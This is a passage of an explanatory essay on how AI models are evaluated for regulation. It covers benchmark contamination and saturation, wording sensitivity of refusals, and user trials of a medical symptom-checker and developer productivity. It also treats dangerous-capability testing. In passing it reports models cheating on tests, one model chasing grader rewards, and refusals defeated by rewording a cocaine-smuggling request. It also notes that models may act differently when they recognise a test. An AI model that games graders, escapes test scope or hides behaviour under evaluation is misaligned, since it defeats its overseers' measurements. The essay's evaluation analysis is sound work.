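One result looks like a labelling error. The sorter labelled 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is hard to believe of an academic exam. It also labelled exactly 1,852 of the exam's questions as tests of hallucination.

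The zero counts are the most reliable finding. An exam question can test whether a model knows what human oversight is, but it gives the model no overseer to evade, so sorting the questions more accurately would hardly change the count. A regulator who received all six scores would have no evidence either way on the risk that a model evades oversight.

### Questions the model has already seen

A benchmark is supposed to measure how a model handles new questions. But developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which often includes published benchmark questions. The model can then score well partly from memory, an effect researchers call contamination. *The Benchmark Ceiling* reports documented cases in GPT-4, Llama 2 and other leading models. Easy questions are more likely to leak because they circulate widely, while specialists tend to write the hardest ones under tighter control.

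Developers can also openly train a model for a test. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on data from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. This may be a sensible way to improve a model's mathematics, but it makes the model's later scores on those benchmarks weaker evidence of skill on other problems.

Some answers leak during the test itself, because models can now search files and use tools. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when a model solves a task with information it would not have in the realistic setting, and found this in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the SWE-bench software-repair benchmark. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules prohibit. It treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

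The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and combines the results in an index, raised the share of hidden tests in that index from 20 to 45 per cent over two revisions, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report from 2026. Secrecy makes regulation harder, because outsiders can't check whether hidden questions are fair or relevant to the risk in question. *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends publishing the procedures (who writes the questions and how often they change) while protecting the questions. A documentation rule that forced developers to publish every question would gradually make the tests unreliable.

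### Scores near the top

In 2020, when the best method scored about 37 per cent on MedQA, a ten-point difference between two models was informative. Once every leading model scores above 90, their scores can't differ by much. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, a 2026 review of Anthropic's models, reports 94 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and says Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated.

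*The Benchmark Ceiling* gives a question's contribution to B as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current AI models, and z runs from 0 to 1 according to how far the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability match, so a question that all leading models get right, or all get wrong, adds almost nothing. As c rises, the useful part of a fixed benchmark shrinks to its hardest questions, which are also the most expensive to replace because few people can write them. This account is theoretical, but the history fits it. AI models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark designed to be harder than its predecessor, within 18 months of its release.

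When index makers change their tests, the results change too. TRT Haber reports that Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in the week after it first scored GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 initially led Astra by 66 points to 61. Four days later the firm dropped GPQA Diamond and added new tests, and the lead narrowed to 57 points to 55. Three days after that it added tests of terminal use and office automation, and both models scored 53. The scores fell even though neither model had got worse. If a statute had set a passing mark of 60 on that index, both models would have gone from passing to failing within four days.

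A score near the maximum means different things for the two dangers in the symptom-checker example. A regulator can still tell from a perfect score on a hacking benchmark that the model is capable, but not how much more it can do. A near-perfect score on medical questions doesn't show whether the model is ready for patients or the questions are just too easy for it.

### Small changes of wording

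A benchmark normally includes only one wording of each question, but people phrase the same request in different ways. Stanovsky and colleagues tested how much this matters for safety. They took 160 harmful requests, ten in each of 16 categories, from AIRBench, a benchmark based on government rules and company policies. For each request they wrote 20 versions that kept the harmful content and changed only the framing, such as the opening sentence, capitalization or punctuation. They gave every version to 11 models, and an automated judge scored whether each of the 35,200 responses was a proper refusal.

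One pair of prompts requested a plan to smuggle cocaine into the United States. The model Qwen2-7B complied with the prompt that began by asking it to assist with the task that follows, but refused the one that began by telling it that it was a helpful assistant.

For most of the 11 models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between the best and the worst wording. For one, Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by as much as 20. The researchers also compared wordings in pairs, and in the median case 11 of 45 pairs differed by more than chance would explain. (Twenty wordings make 190 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain why it counts 45.)

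The paper doesn't report repeated runs of the same wording, so some of the spread could be randomness in the models' output. But randomness alone should make only about one pair in twenty look different, and the researchers found about one in four. A more serious limit is that the models had about 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and none is close to the frontier of late 2026. Developers have since put much more work into making models refuse consistently, and the size of the effect in a model such as Fable 5.2 is unknown.

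Whether five points is a lot depends on what the score is used for. An official who wants to know roughly how often a model refuses could accept that margin if the developer reported the spread and not only the best figure. The average matters much less for misuse, because a person who wants smuggling advice can keep rewording the request until one version works. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can't support regulatory approval and propose rules that avoid them. That goes further than their data, but the experiment does show that a safety score from a single wording overstates how precisely anyone knows the model's behaviour. The symptom-checker has the same problem, because patients will describe a tight chest in different words.

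### What an average hides

If one in fifty people who consult the symptom-checker has an emergency, an app that missed every emergency and got everyone else right would score 98 per cent. The usual remedy is to report accuracy on emergencies separately, but the designers of a general benchmark have no reason to do so, because they had no particular app in mind.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a general index from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale so that people can compare models over time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* broke the index down by subject when the model came out. Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A regulator worried about attacks on computer networks would care more about software than mathematics, and the overall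 score ranks the two models in the wrong order for that purpose.

Partial credit can hide how rarely a model completes a whole task correctly. Artificial Analysis built its AA-Briefcase benchmark from long office projects with thousands of source files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other model tested, but met all of them on only 3 per cent of tasks. The stronger models satisfied the obvious requirements but missed details that depended on combining several sources. A busy user can easily overlook such errors.

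Models with similar skills can still behave differently. In mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on Epoch's index and were close on the Artificial Analysis index. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, put both at 62 on the latter, with Fable ahead only at its most expensive setting. He describes Astra as highly intelligent but bad at working out what the user wanted, and prone to chase whatever an automated grader will reward. That judgement rests on users' reports and personal impressions, which are weaker evidence than a measured rate, but a reader could not detect the problem from the overall scores.

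Accuracy also doesn't show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Two models that each failed on 100 questions out of 1,000 would have the same accuracy, even if the first gave 50 confident wrong answers, the second gave only 4, and both declined to answer the rest. For someone asking the symptom-checker about a rash, "I don't know, see a doctor" is much better than a wrong diagnosis. The number of wrong answers should be considered together with accuracy, though, because a model that declined every question would give no wrong answers and be useless.

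A benchmark can count wrong guesses separately from "I don't know" answers, and score software skill separately from mathematics. Much of the trouble with averages therefore comes from which results developers report. A law could address that part by listing the properties they must report separately.

### The case for benchmarks

One argument against replacing benchmarks is how much they do for the money. Even on AA-Briefcase, which is elaborate for a benchmark, the most expensive model cost a little over $31 a task. Running all 91 tasks would therefore cost about $2,800 with that model and less than $4 with the cheapest. A regulator could afford to repeat such a test for every new version of a model, but could hardly afford to repeat a study of real patients that often.

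Benchmarks are also repeatable. Another laboratory can run the same questions, and any difference in the results points to a specific cause, such as a different setting. The tasks Epoch takes from its own office are closer to real work, but Epoch's staff have to grade them by hand.

People designed benchmarks to compare models, and the scores are somewhat reliable for that purpose. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had led Epoch's general index, also came first on its office tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which people judge whether a model's work on real freelance projects is as good as a paid professional's. It finds that the newest models automate substantially more of that work than their predecessors did, as their higher benchmark scores would suggest. The scores rank models in roughly the right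 order, but they don't show whether the best one is good enough, which is usually what a regulator has to decide.

Even comparing models requires testing them under identical conditions. At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the two models ran at different settings and that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. Those nine make up 7 per cent of the test, enough to move Fable's score by a few points either way. A duty to describe methods would show regulators such differences, which is a good argument for documentation.

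Saturation may also be less serious than it looks, as Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks for Epoch AI, argue in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* They also discuss how AI can speed up the writing of new benchmarks. Developers keep releasing harder tests, and Fable 5 scored well below the maximum on one of them, AA-Briefcase. Quality is a separate worry. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch published verdicts on four existing benchmarks in October 2026 and found three of them flawed. It lacked the information to judge another four.

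Benchmarks are most useful as a cheap way to decide which models need more expensive tests, because their worrying results are more reliable than their reassuring ones. If a model fails medical exam questions, a regulator can keep it out of a symptom-checker without a trial on patients. If a model solves most of a hacking benchmark, the regulator has reason to pay for a closer test. Leaked questions might have inflated the score, but then the only harm is one unnecessary test. Leaks, omissions and weak efforts to draw out a model's abilities can accidentally produce reassuring results, such as a high medical score or a low hacking score, so a regulator should seek more evidence before relying on them. Screening also requires a benchmark that covers the danger, and the six that Prandi and colleagues examined had no questions about evading human oversight.

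## How a test for a specific use works

If the model behind the symptom-checker passes benchmark screening, the app's maker still needs a use-case test for evidence that the finished product is fit for release. There is no single official method, but the main steps are fairly uncontroversial, and medical device regulators already ask for many of them. The testers write down what the app is for, who will use it, which mistakes matter and how good the results must be before they collect any results. Then they test the whole app with people like its intended users, compare them with people who don't have the app, and keep checking after release.

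### The use and the people

"Medical advice" is too broad to test. A narrower statement might be that adults in the UK describe a new symptom in writing, and the app advises them whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. The maker would also list exclusions, such as children, pregnant women and people already in treatment for a serious illness. Each exclusion makes the test smaller and limits what the maker can claim from it. Some parents will use the app for their children anyway, and the test will provide no evidence about how well it works for them.

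The app's users are people who feel ill, often at night, and who may be frightened, unsure what to mention or keen to hear that nothing is wrong. A test on medical students would leave out most of these conditions. The app also affects people who never open it, such as staff and other patients in the emergency departments where it sends users. With a recruitment tool, the recruiter is the user, but its errors mostly harm job applicants.

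Testers also have to decide where their cases come from. Epoch AI compared the sources used by three benchmarks of paid work. The Remote Labor Index takes its projects from the freelance platform Upwork, whereas experts devised the tasks in APEX-Agents and GDPval. The Upwork projects are more realistic, but the index can use only those whose output people can judge by eye, so it leans towards multimedia work. The symptom-checker's maker must also choose between real and devised cases. Records of calls to a telephone advice line would contain real people's descriptions of their symptoms, but they would leave out everyone who decided not to ring.

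### Missed emergencies and false alarms

The app can fail to send someone to hospital who needs to go, or it can send someone who doesn't. Testers measure these errors separately. Sensitivity is the share of people who need hospital care that the app sends to hospital, and specificity is the share of people who don't need it that the app doesn't send. Suppose the app scores 90 per cent on both.

Testers often build a test set that is half ill and half healthy, because that is an efficient way to measure both rates. In a set of 1,000 cases, the app would raise 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90 per cent of its alarms would be right. Now suppose 10,000 people use the app after release, and 2 per cent of them are ill:

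| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| App raises an alarm | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| App raises no alarm | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 alarms are correct, about 16 per cent. The app is exactly as accurate as before, but it now sees 49 healthy people for every ill one, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces more alarms than all the real emergencies do. In general, if s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of users who are ill, the share of alarms that are correct is

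sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

At the same sensitivity, the app would have to clear about 98.2 per cent of healthy users for half of its alarms to be correct.

An alarm that is right 16 per cent of the time may be good enough, depending on what it triggers. Five or six false alarms for each real emergency may be acceptable if the alarm leads to a phone call with a nurse, but probably not if it leads to an ambulance. The maker therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a more cautious version of the app has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent. Among the same 10,000 users, it would miss 10 emergencies instead of 20 and raise 1,960 false alarms instead of 980. If each alarm leads to a hospital trip, the cautious version is better only if one missed emergency is worse than 98 needless trips.

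No experiment can determine that number. A patient, a doctor and the manager of a crowded emergency department might well choose different numbers, and the maker, which pays for none of the needless trips, might choose another. The choice should at least be written down before anyone knows which version it favours.

### The passing level

The same goes for the pass mark, which is why the EU's Article 9 will require providers to fix their thresholds in advance. The pass mark also determines how large the test has to be. Suppose the maker decides that the app must catch at least 90 per cent of emergencies, and it catches 38 out of 40 in the test. That is 95 per cent, but with so few cases the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 90 per cent. If the app catches 380 out of 400, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points and the result is convincing.

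The maker would have to follow 20,000 ordinary users to find 400 emergencies, because only 2 per cent of them are ill. A test set with extra ill people avoids this, and it doesn't distort the results if the testers report sensitivity and specificity separately and then calculate how many alarms to expect in the real population. They have to assume that the ill people in the set resemble the ill people who will use the app, which matters because textbook heart attacks are easier to spot than the ones with vague symptoms that many patients have.

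Sometimes a person who would use the work can set the standard for passing directly. When Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand parts of his job to AI in February 2026, he counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result in practice, according to Epoch AI. That standard is demanding and easy to understand. Users of the symptom-checker can't set a standard this way, because a user who feels reassured can't tell whether the reassurance was correct.

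### Medical advice in the hands of the public

Testing the whole system with realistic users is the most expensive step, so companies have the most reason to skip it. The best evidence against skipping it is a randomised trial, led from the University of Oxford, that Bean, Payne and colleagues describe in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). LLMs are large language models, the kind behind most chatbots.

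Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action in each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant web searches or their own knowledge. Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

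They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per model, and ran a version in which other language models played the patients.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the right course of action about as often as people using a model, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Most people in every group chose the wrong course of action, and people both with and without a model tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

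The transcripts show that information was lost both before and after the models answered. The models named a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with about 95 per cent when they had the whole scenario. One reason is that users left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Once the models had answered, users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34 per cent were right, while 39 per cent of the conditions in users' final answers were right.

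Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether an exam benchmark would have predicted these results. They took the 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' results on both tasks in all ten scenarios. The model's exam score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons and was largely unrelated to how well users did. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the answer right.

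The results from simulated patients give companies reason to be cautious about replacing people with software in their tests. The simulated patients did better than real participants, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard when choosing what to do, and did not predict which they would find hard when naming conditions.

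### How far the medical trial reaches

The participants weren't ill. They read a prepared description, whereas a real patient has to notice the symptoms first. Real fear might also make people more or less careful. Bean and colleagues chose scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend moving to more realistic conditions only once models succeed in this kind of test.

The scoring was also cruder than a regulator would want. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice, so sending a mild case to hospital was penalized as much as leaving a dangerous one at home. Naming one relevant condition counted as a success, so listing more conditions improved the chance of success. That may have favored the models, since participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, but it doesn't explain why people with a model did worse than people without one.

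The larger doubt is that all three models are now several generations old, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. The models were also general chatbots, not an app built for patients. A good app might question users as a doctor does and then give a single clear recommendation, which would address both of the losses in the transcripts. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

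Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, concluded in the University of Oxford (2026) announcement of the results that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports a narrower conclusion, that three models from 2024 did not help members of the public through a plain chat window. It also found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how people would do. That finding has lasted better, because a newer model doesn't make those substitutes valid.

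### Comparison with people who don't have the tool

People using the models chose correctly about 43 per cent of the time, and people without them did no better, so for that decision the models were useless rather than harmful. They do seem to have made people somewhat worse at naming conditions. Without a control group, a regulator would have seen only the 43 per cent figure and might have banned the models at once.

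Comparing the tool only with the model on its own would give a different result, because people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and another in which doctors using a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the people using it. By including users in a test, the maker can learn whether to improve the model or the way the app interacts with people.

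Two trials of experienced programmers by the research organisation METR (2026) show that users' opinions are a poor replacement for a control group. In the first, between February and June 2025, 16 open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them a good deal of time, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer.

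The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, working on more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both intervals include no effect, running from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

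METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the developers who gained most from AI had stopped cooperating with the experiment. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, and another completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could say exactly how long each task had taken. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change and plans to redesign the study.

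The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6 per cent speedup overall. The estimate was 12 per cent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 per cent for the developer with the largest estimated gain. These figures fit METR's explanation, since developers probably withheld the kinds of task where AI helps most. But a reanalysis can't measure the speedup on tasks that nobody submitted, and the largest of 57 estimates is likely to be partly due to luck.

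One fix METR is considering is to give everyone fixed tasks, as the Oxford-led trial did with its scenarios. Participants then couldn't hold back the tasks they most want AI for, but they would no longer be working on their own tasks. Another is to assign each person to work either with or without AI throughout. This would make participants less likely to hold back tasks, but it would probably drive away even more of the keenest AI users.

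A symptom-checker trial will face the same difficulty. By the time of the Oxford-led trial, one in six American adults consulted chatbots about health at least once a month. People in a control group told to do what they normally do will increasingly use AI too, so the trial will measure whether the app is better than an ordinary chatbot. That may be the more useful comparison for deciding whether to allow the app on the market, provided the testers report that this is what they compared.

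### Work handed over entirely

People used AI to help them in the medical and programming trials, but Epoch AI's study of real work tested whether a model could do a whole task without human help. Mantell and Stewart explain that in the October 2026 round, each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task. The 11 tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects.

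Hong and colleagues took a score of 100 per cent to mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The best models scored 65 per cent, but they may have met the easier criteria first, so they weren't necessarily two-thirds of the way to that point. They were better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a graph cluttered with information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

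In Hong's November round, even the two leaders of Epoch's general index fell short, which is good evidence that the best-ranked model may still not be good enough for a particular job. But the round covered only one small research organisation and a handful of tasks that its own staff chose. It also didn't measure how much time a person could save by correcting a model's draft, which is how most people would use a model.

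### Results that were better than expected

AI is sometimes more useful in practice than a cautious reading of its scores would suggest. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, from their set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. An average score of 65 per cent would not have shown this. A company that waited for an overall score of 100 per cent before automating anything would miss out on automating the tasks that AI can already do.

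People can also correct a model's mistakes. Some participants in the Oxford-led trial noticed that a conversation was going wrong and steered it back, which no exam benchmark allows for. And if METR is right about its missing developers, many programmers were gaining more from AI by late 2025 than the trial could measure. Fewer such cases are documented than the reverse, perhaps partly because researchers in these studies are usually looking for failures. Still, a law that required use-case tests would sometimes clear a product that looked doubtful on benchmarks.

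### Checks after release and the age of a result

The pre-release test depends on assumptions about who will use the app, and the maker can check some of them after release. If 2 per cent of users are ill and the app works as it did in the test, it should raise an alarm for about 11.6 per cent of users. If that figure rises to 20 per cent, either the users or the app has changed, and the maker should find out which.

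Missed emergencies are harder to count. If the app wrongly tells someone to stay at home, they may go to a hospital that doesn't know about the app, so the maker has to follow up a sample of users or, with their consent, link its records to the hospital's.

The users can change while the app stays the same. Suppose a health service starts directing callers to the app, and the share of users who are ill rises from 2 to 10 per cent. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the app would miss 100 emergencies in every 10,000 users instead of 20. A maker that tracked only the share of alarms that were correct would see it rise from 16 to 50 per cent and think that all was well.

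The app will also change, probably more often than its users do. The maker may switch to a new model, rewrite the instructions or redesign the screen where people type, and any of these could alter the advice. The Decoder reports that the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent in eight months, so a finding that AI can't do some job may be out of date within a year. A finding that a system is safe can go out of date just as fast, since an update that improves the advice on average can make it worse for one group of patients.

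A sensible compromise is to rerun a fixed set of scenarios automatically after every change, and to repeat the trial with people after a large change or when the automatic results shift. The trial need not be very expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in all, although the time of seven doctors and the research team must have cost far more. Speed was a bigger problem. They first released their results in April 2025, about six months after they finished collecting data, and the journal version followed in February 2026. A company running its own test wouldn't have to wait for a journal, but it would still need weeks to recruit people and analyse what they did, and by then its developers might be ready to replace the model.

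Even an up-to-date result covers only the use that the testers stated. If the same company wanted its app to explain blood test results, it could keep its software and its methods of recruiting people, but it would have to work out again which errors could occur, how serious they would be and what level counts as passing, and then run a new trial. The developer of the underlying model could not do this for every product its customers build, because there may be thousands.

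## How a test for a dangerous capability works

A developer can test whether its model would help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure common to the big developers' safety plans. Testers work out how a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer deals with the risk before releasing the model or training it further. Careful testers also compare what people can do with the model's help to what they can do without it, and decide beforehand which results will lead to action.

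### From a feared harm to a task

Testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might do the harm, what resources they have and what they would need to do. For example, someone who wants to steal a company's research has to get into its network, move from machine to machine and take over an administrator's account without anyone noticing. The test should concentrate on the steps where such people now get stuck, because a model that helps only with steps they can already manage adds little danger.

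In biology, people often get stuck on practical skill. The molecular biologist Erika DeBenedicts, quoted in the blog Planned Obsolescence, compares trying a new laboratory procedure to cooking, where a good recipe doesn't guarantee perfect meringues on the first attempt in your own kitchen. A test of what a model knows about viruses may therefore leave out the hardest part of making one.

Testers can't let a model carry out a real attack, so they use a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for it. A proxy can rule out a danger only if every way of causing the harm requires the ability it tests. Suppose testers assume that breaking into a network requires writing malicious software, and they find that the model can't write it. They would wrongly conclude that the model is harmless if it could instead get in by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

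### Question sets, practical tasks and experts

Question sets are the cheapest proxies. They are benchmarks for which experts write questions about a dangerous field and try to make the answers hard to find online. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. But a model can answer an expert's question well and still be little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask.

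In a practical task, the model does part of the work itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents software tools and had them design DNA sequences and write instructions for a laboratory robot. The eight frontier models it tested matched or exceeded human experts, whose attempts took 175 hours in total.

Cybersecurity tests often use practical tasks too. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.2 search for 1,829 already published software flaws, and it found 89.6 per cent of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off. The training data may have included descriptions of some of those flaws, so finding previously unknown flaws is better evidence of a model's ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that Astra found and exploited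 several such flaws in widely used software and mobile systems, all of which GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

Expert red-teaming takes longer. Specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model, and other specialists judge how good that help was. Anthropic ran such an exercise on Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the results. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

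The feasibility scores are reassuring. The time savings are only estimates, because the quoted results include no comparison group working without the model. Such estimates can be wrong. In METR's first trial, programmers expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down.

A human uplift study provides the missing comparison because some participants work without the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. In the Oxford-led medical trial, for example, people with a chatbot were worse at naming conditions than people without one.

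### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The strongest uplift study in biology so far is a trial by the research group Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a procedure or told them which materials to use.

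The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus.

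| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success that experts and forecasters predicted on all three core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual success on all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Actual success on cell culture alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main measure, and the gap in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, here a rise in the success rate from about 7 to about 12 per cent.

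Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 stages they tracked. Models from mid-2025 therefore probably helped beginners a little and are unlikely to have helped enormously.

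Records of participants' activity suggest why the models helped so little. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and a beginner would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed the model a photograph of their work.

Beginners gain much more from AI on tasks they can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covered eight sets of such tasks. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written tasks, and 47 with scientific training did those that needed programming. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The study was small, and because most of the tasks were benchmark questions,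 much of the gain may come from participants passing on the model's answers. Still, for a threat that consists mainly of computer work, such as a network attack, the gain from AI seems more likely to resemble the one in this study than the one in the laboratory trial.

The laboratory trial also left out buying the materials and setting up a laboratory, and it gave participants the steps as separate tasks. The models in the trial are now well over a year old. METR reports that the trial took four people more than a year, and that four frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, so METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money.

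Some developers run smaller studies that fit their release schedules. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which beginners had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only the model assigned to them. Experts had listed 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. No one tried the plans in a laboratory, so the study couldn't measure practical skill.

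Reflection's comparison group used Kimi K3, a rival model already available, instead of the internet alone. This measures how much releasing Beam would add to the existing danger, which is worth knowing. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each increase in danger can look small while the total keeps growing. A regulator would therefore also want a comparison with a group that has no AI.

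### Drawing out the best performance

The symptom-checker's maker wants to see ordinary people using the app clumsily, but testers of a dangerous capability have to get at least as much out of the model as a patient, skilled attacker would. The EU's Code of Practice also sets this standard.

Better tools alone can change the result considerably. Planned Obsolescence describes a study in which AI did far worse than PhD-level researchers at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The study may have understated the models' abilities because, unlike the researchers, they couldn't use tools. In a cybersecurity example from the same post, the success rate on one type of software flaw rose from 2 to 71 per cent when Google's testers used a newer model with better tools. Those two figures don't show how much of the gain came from the tools, but a developer that had relied on the 2 per cent would have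 badly underestimated the capability.

Testers can also let the model try many times. A model that succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts has a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 12, since 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, so the 72 per cent figure is the relevant one. If each failure risks setting off an alarm, the attacker's chance of success is closer to 10 per cent.

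Companies varied widely in how much elicitation they reported. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' published accounts in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as giving the model a terminal, scoring the best of several attempts and testing versions trained to be helpful without refusing. Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned no elicitation, though they may have done some without reporting it.

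Even a determined tester can be misled, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### A simulated company network

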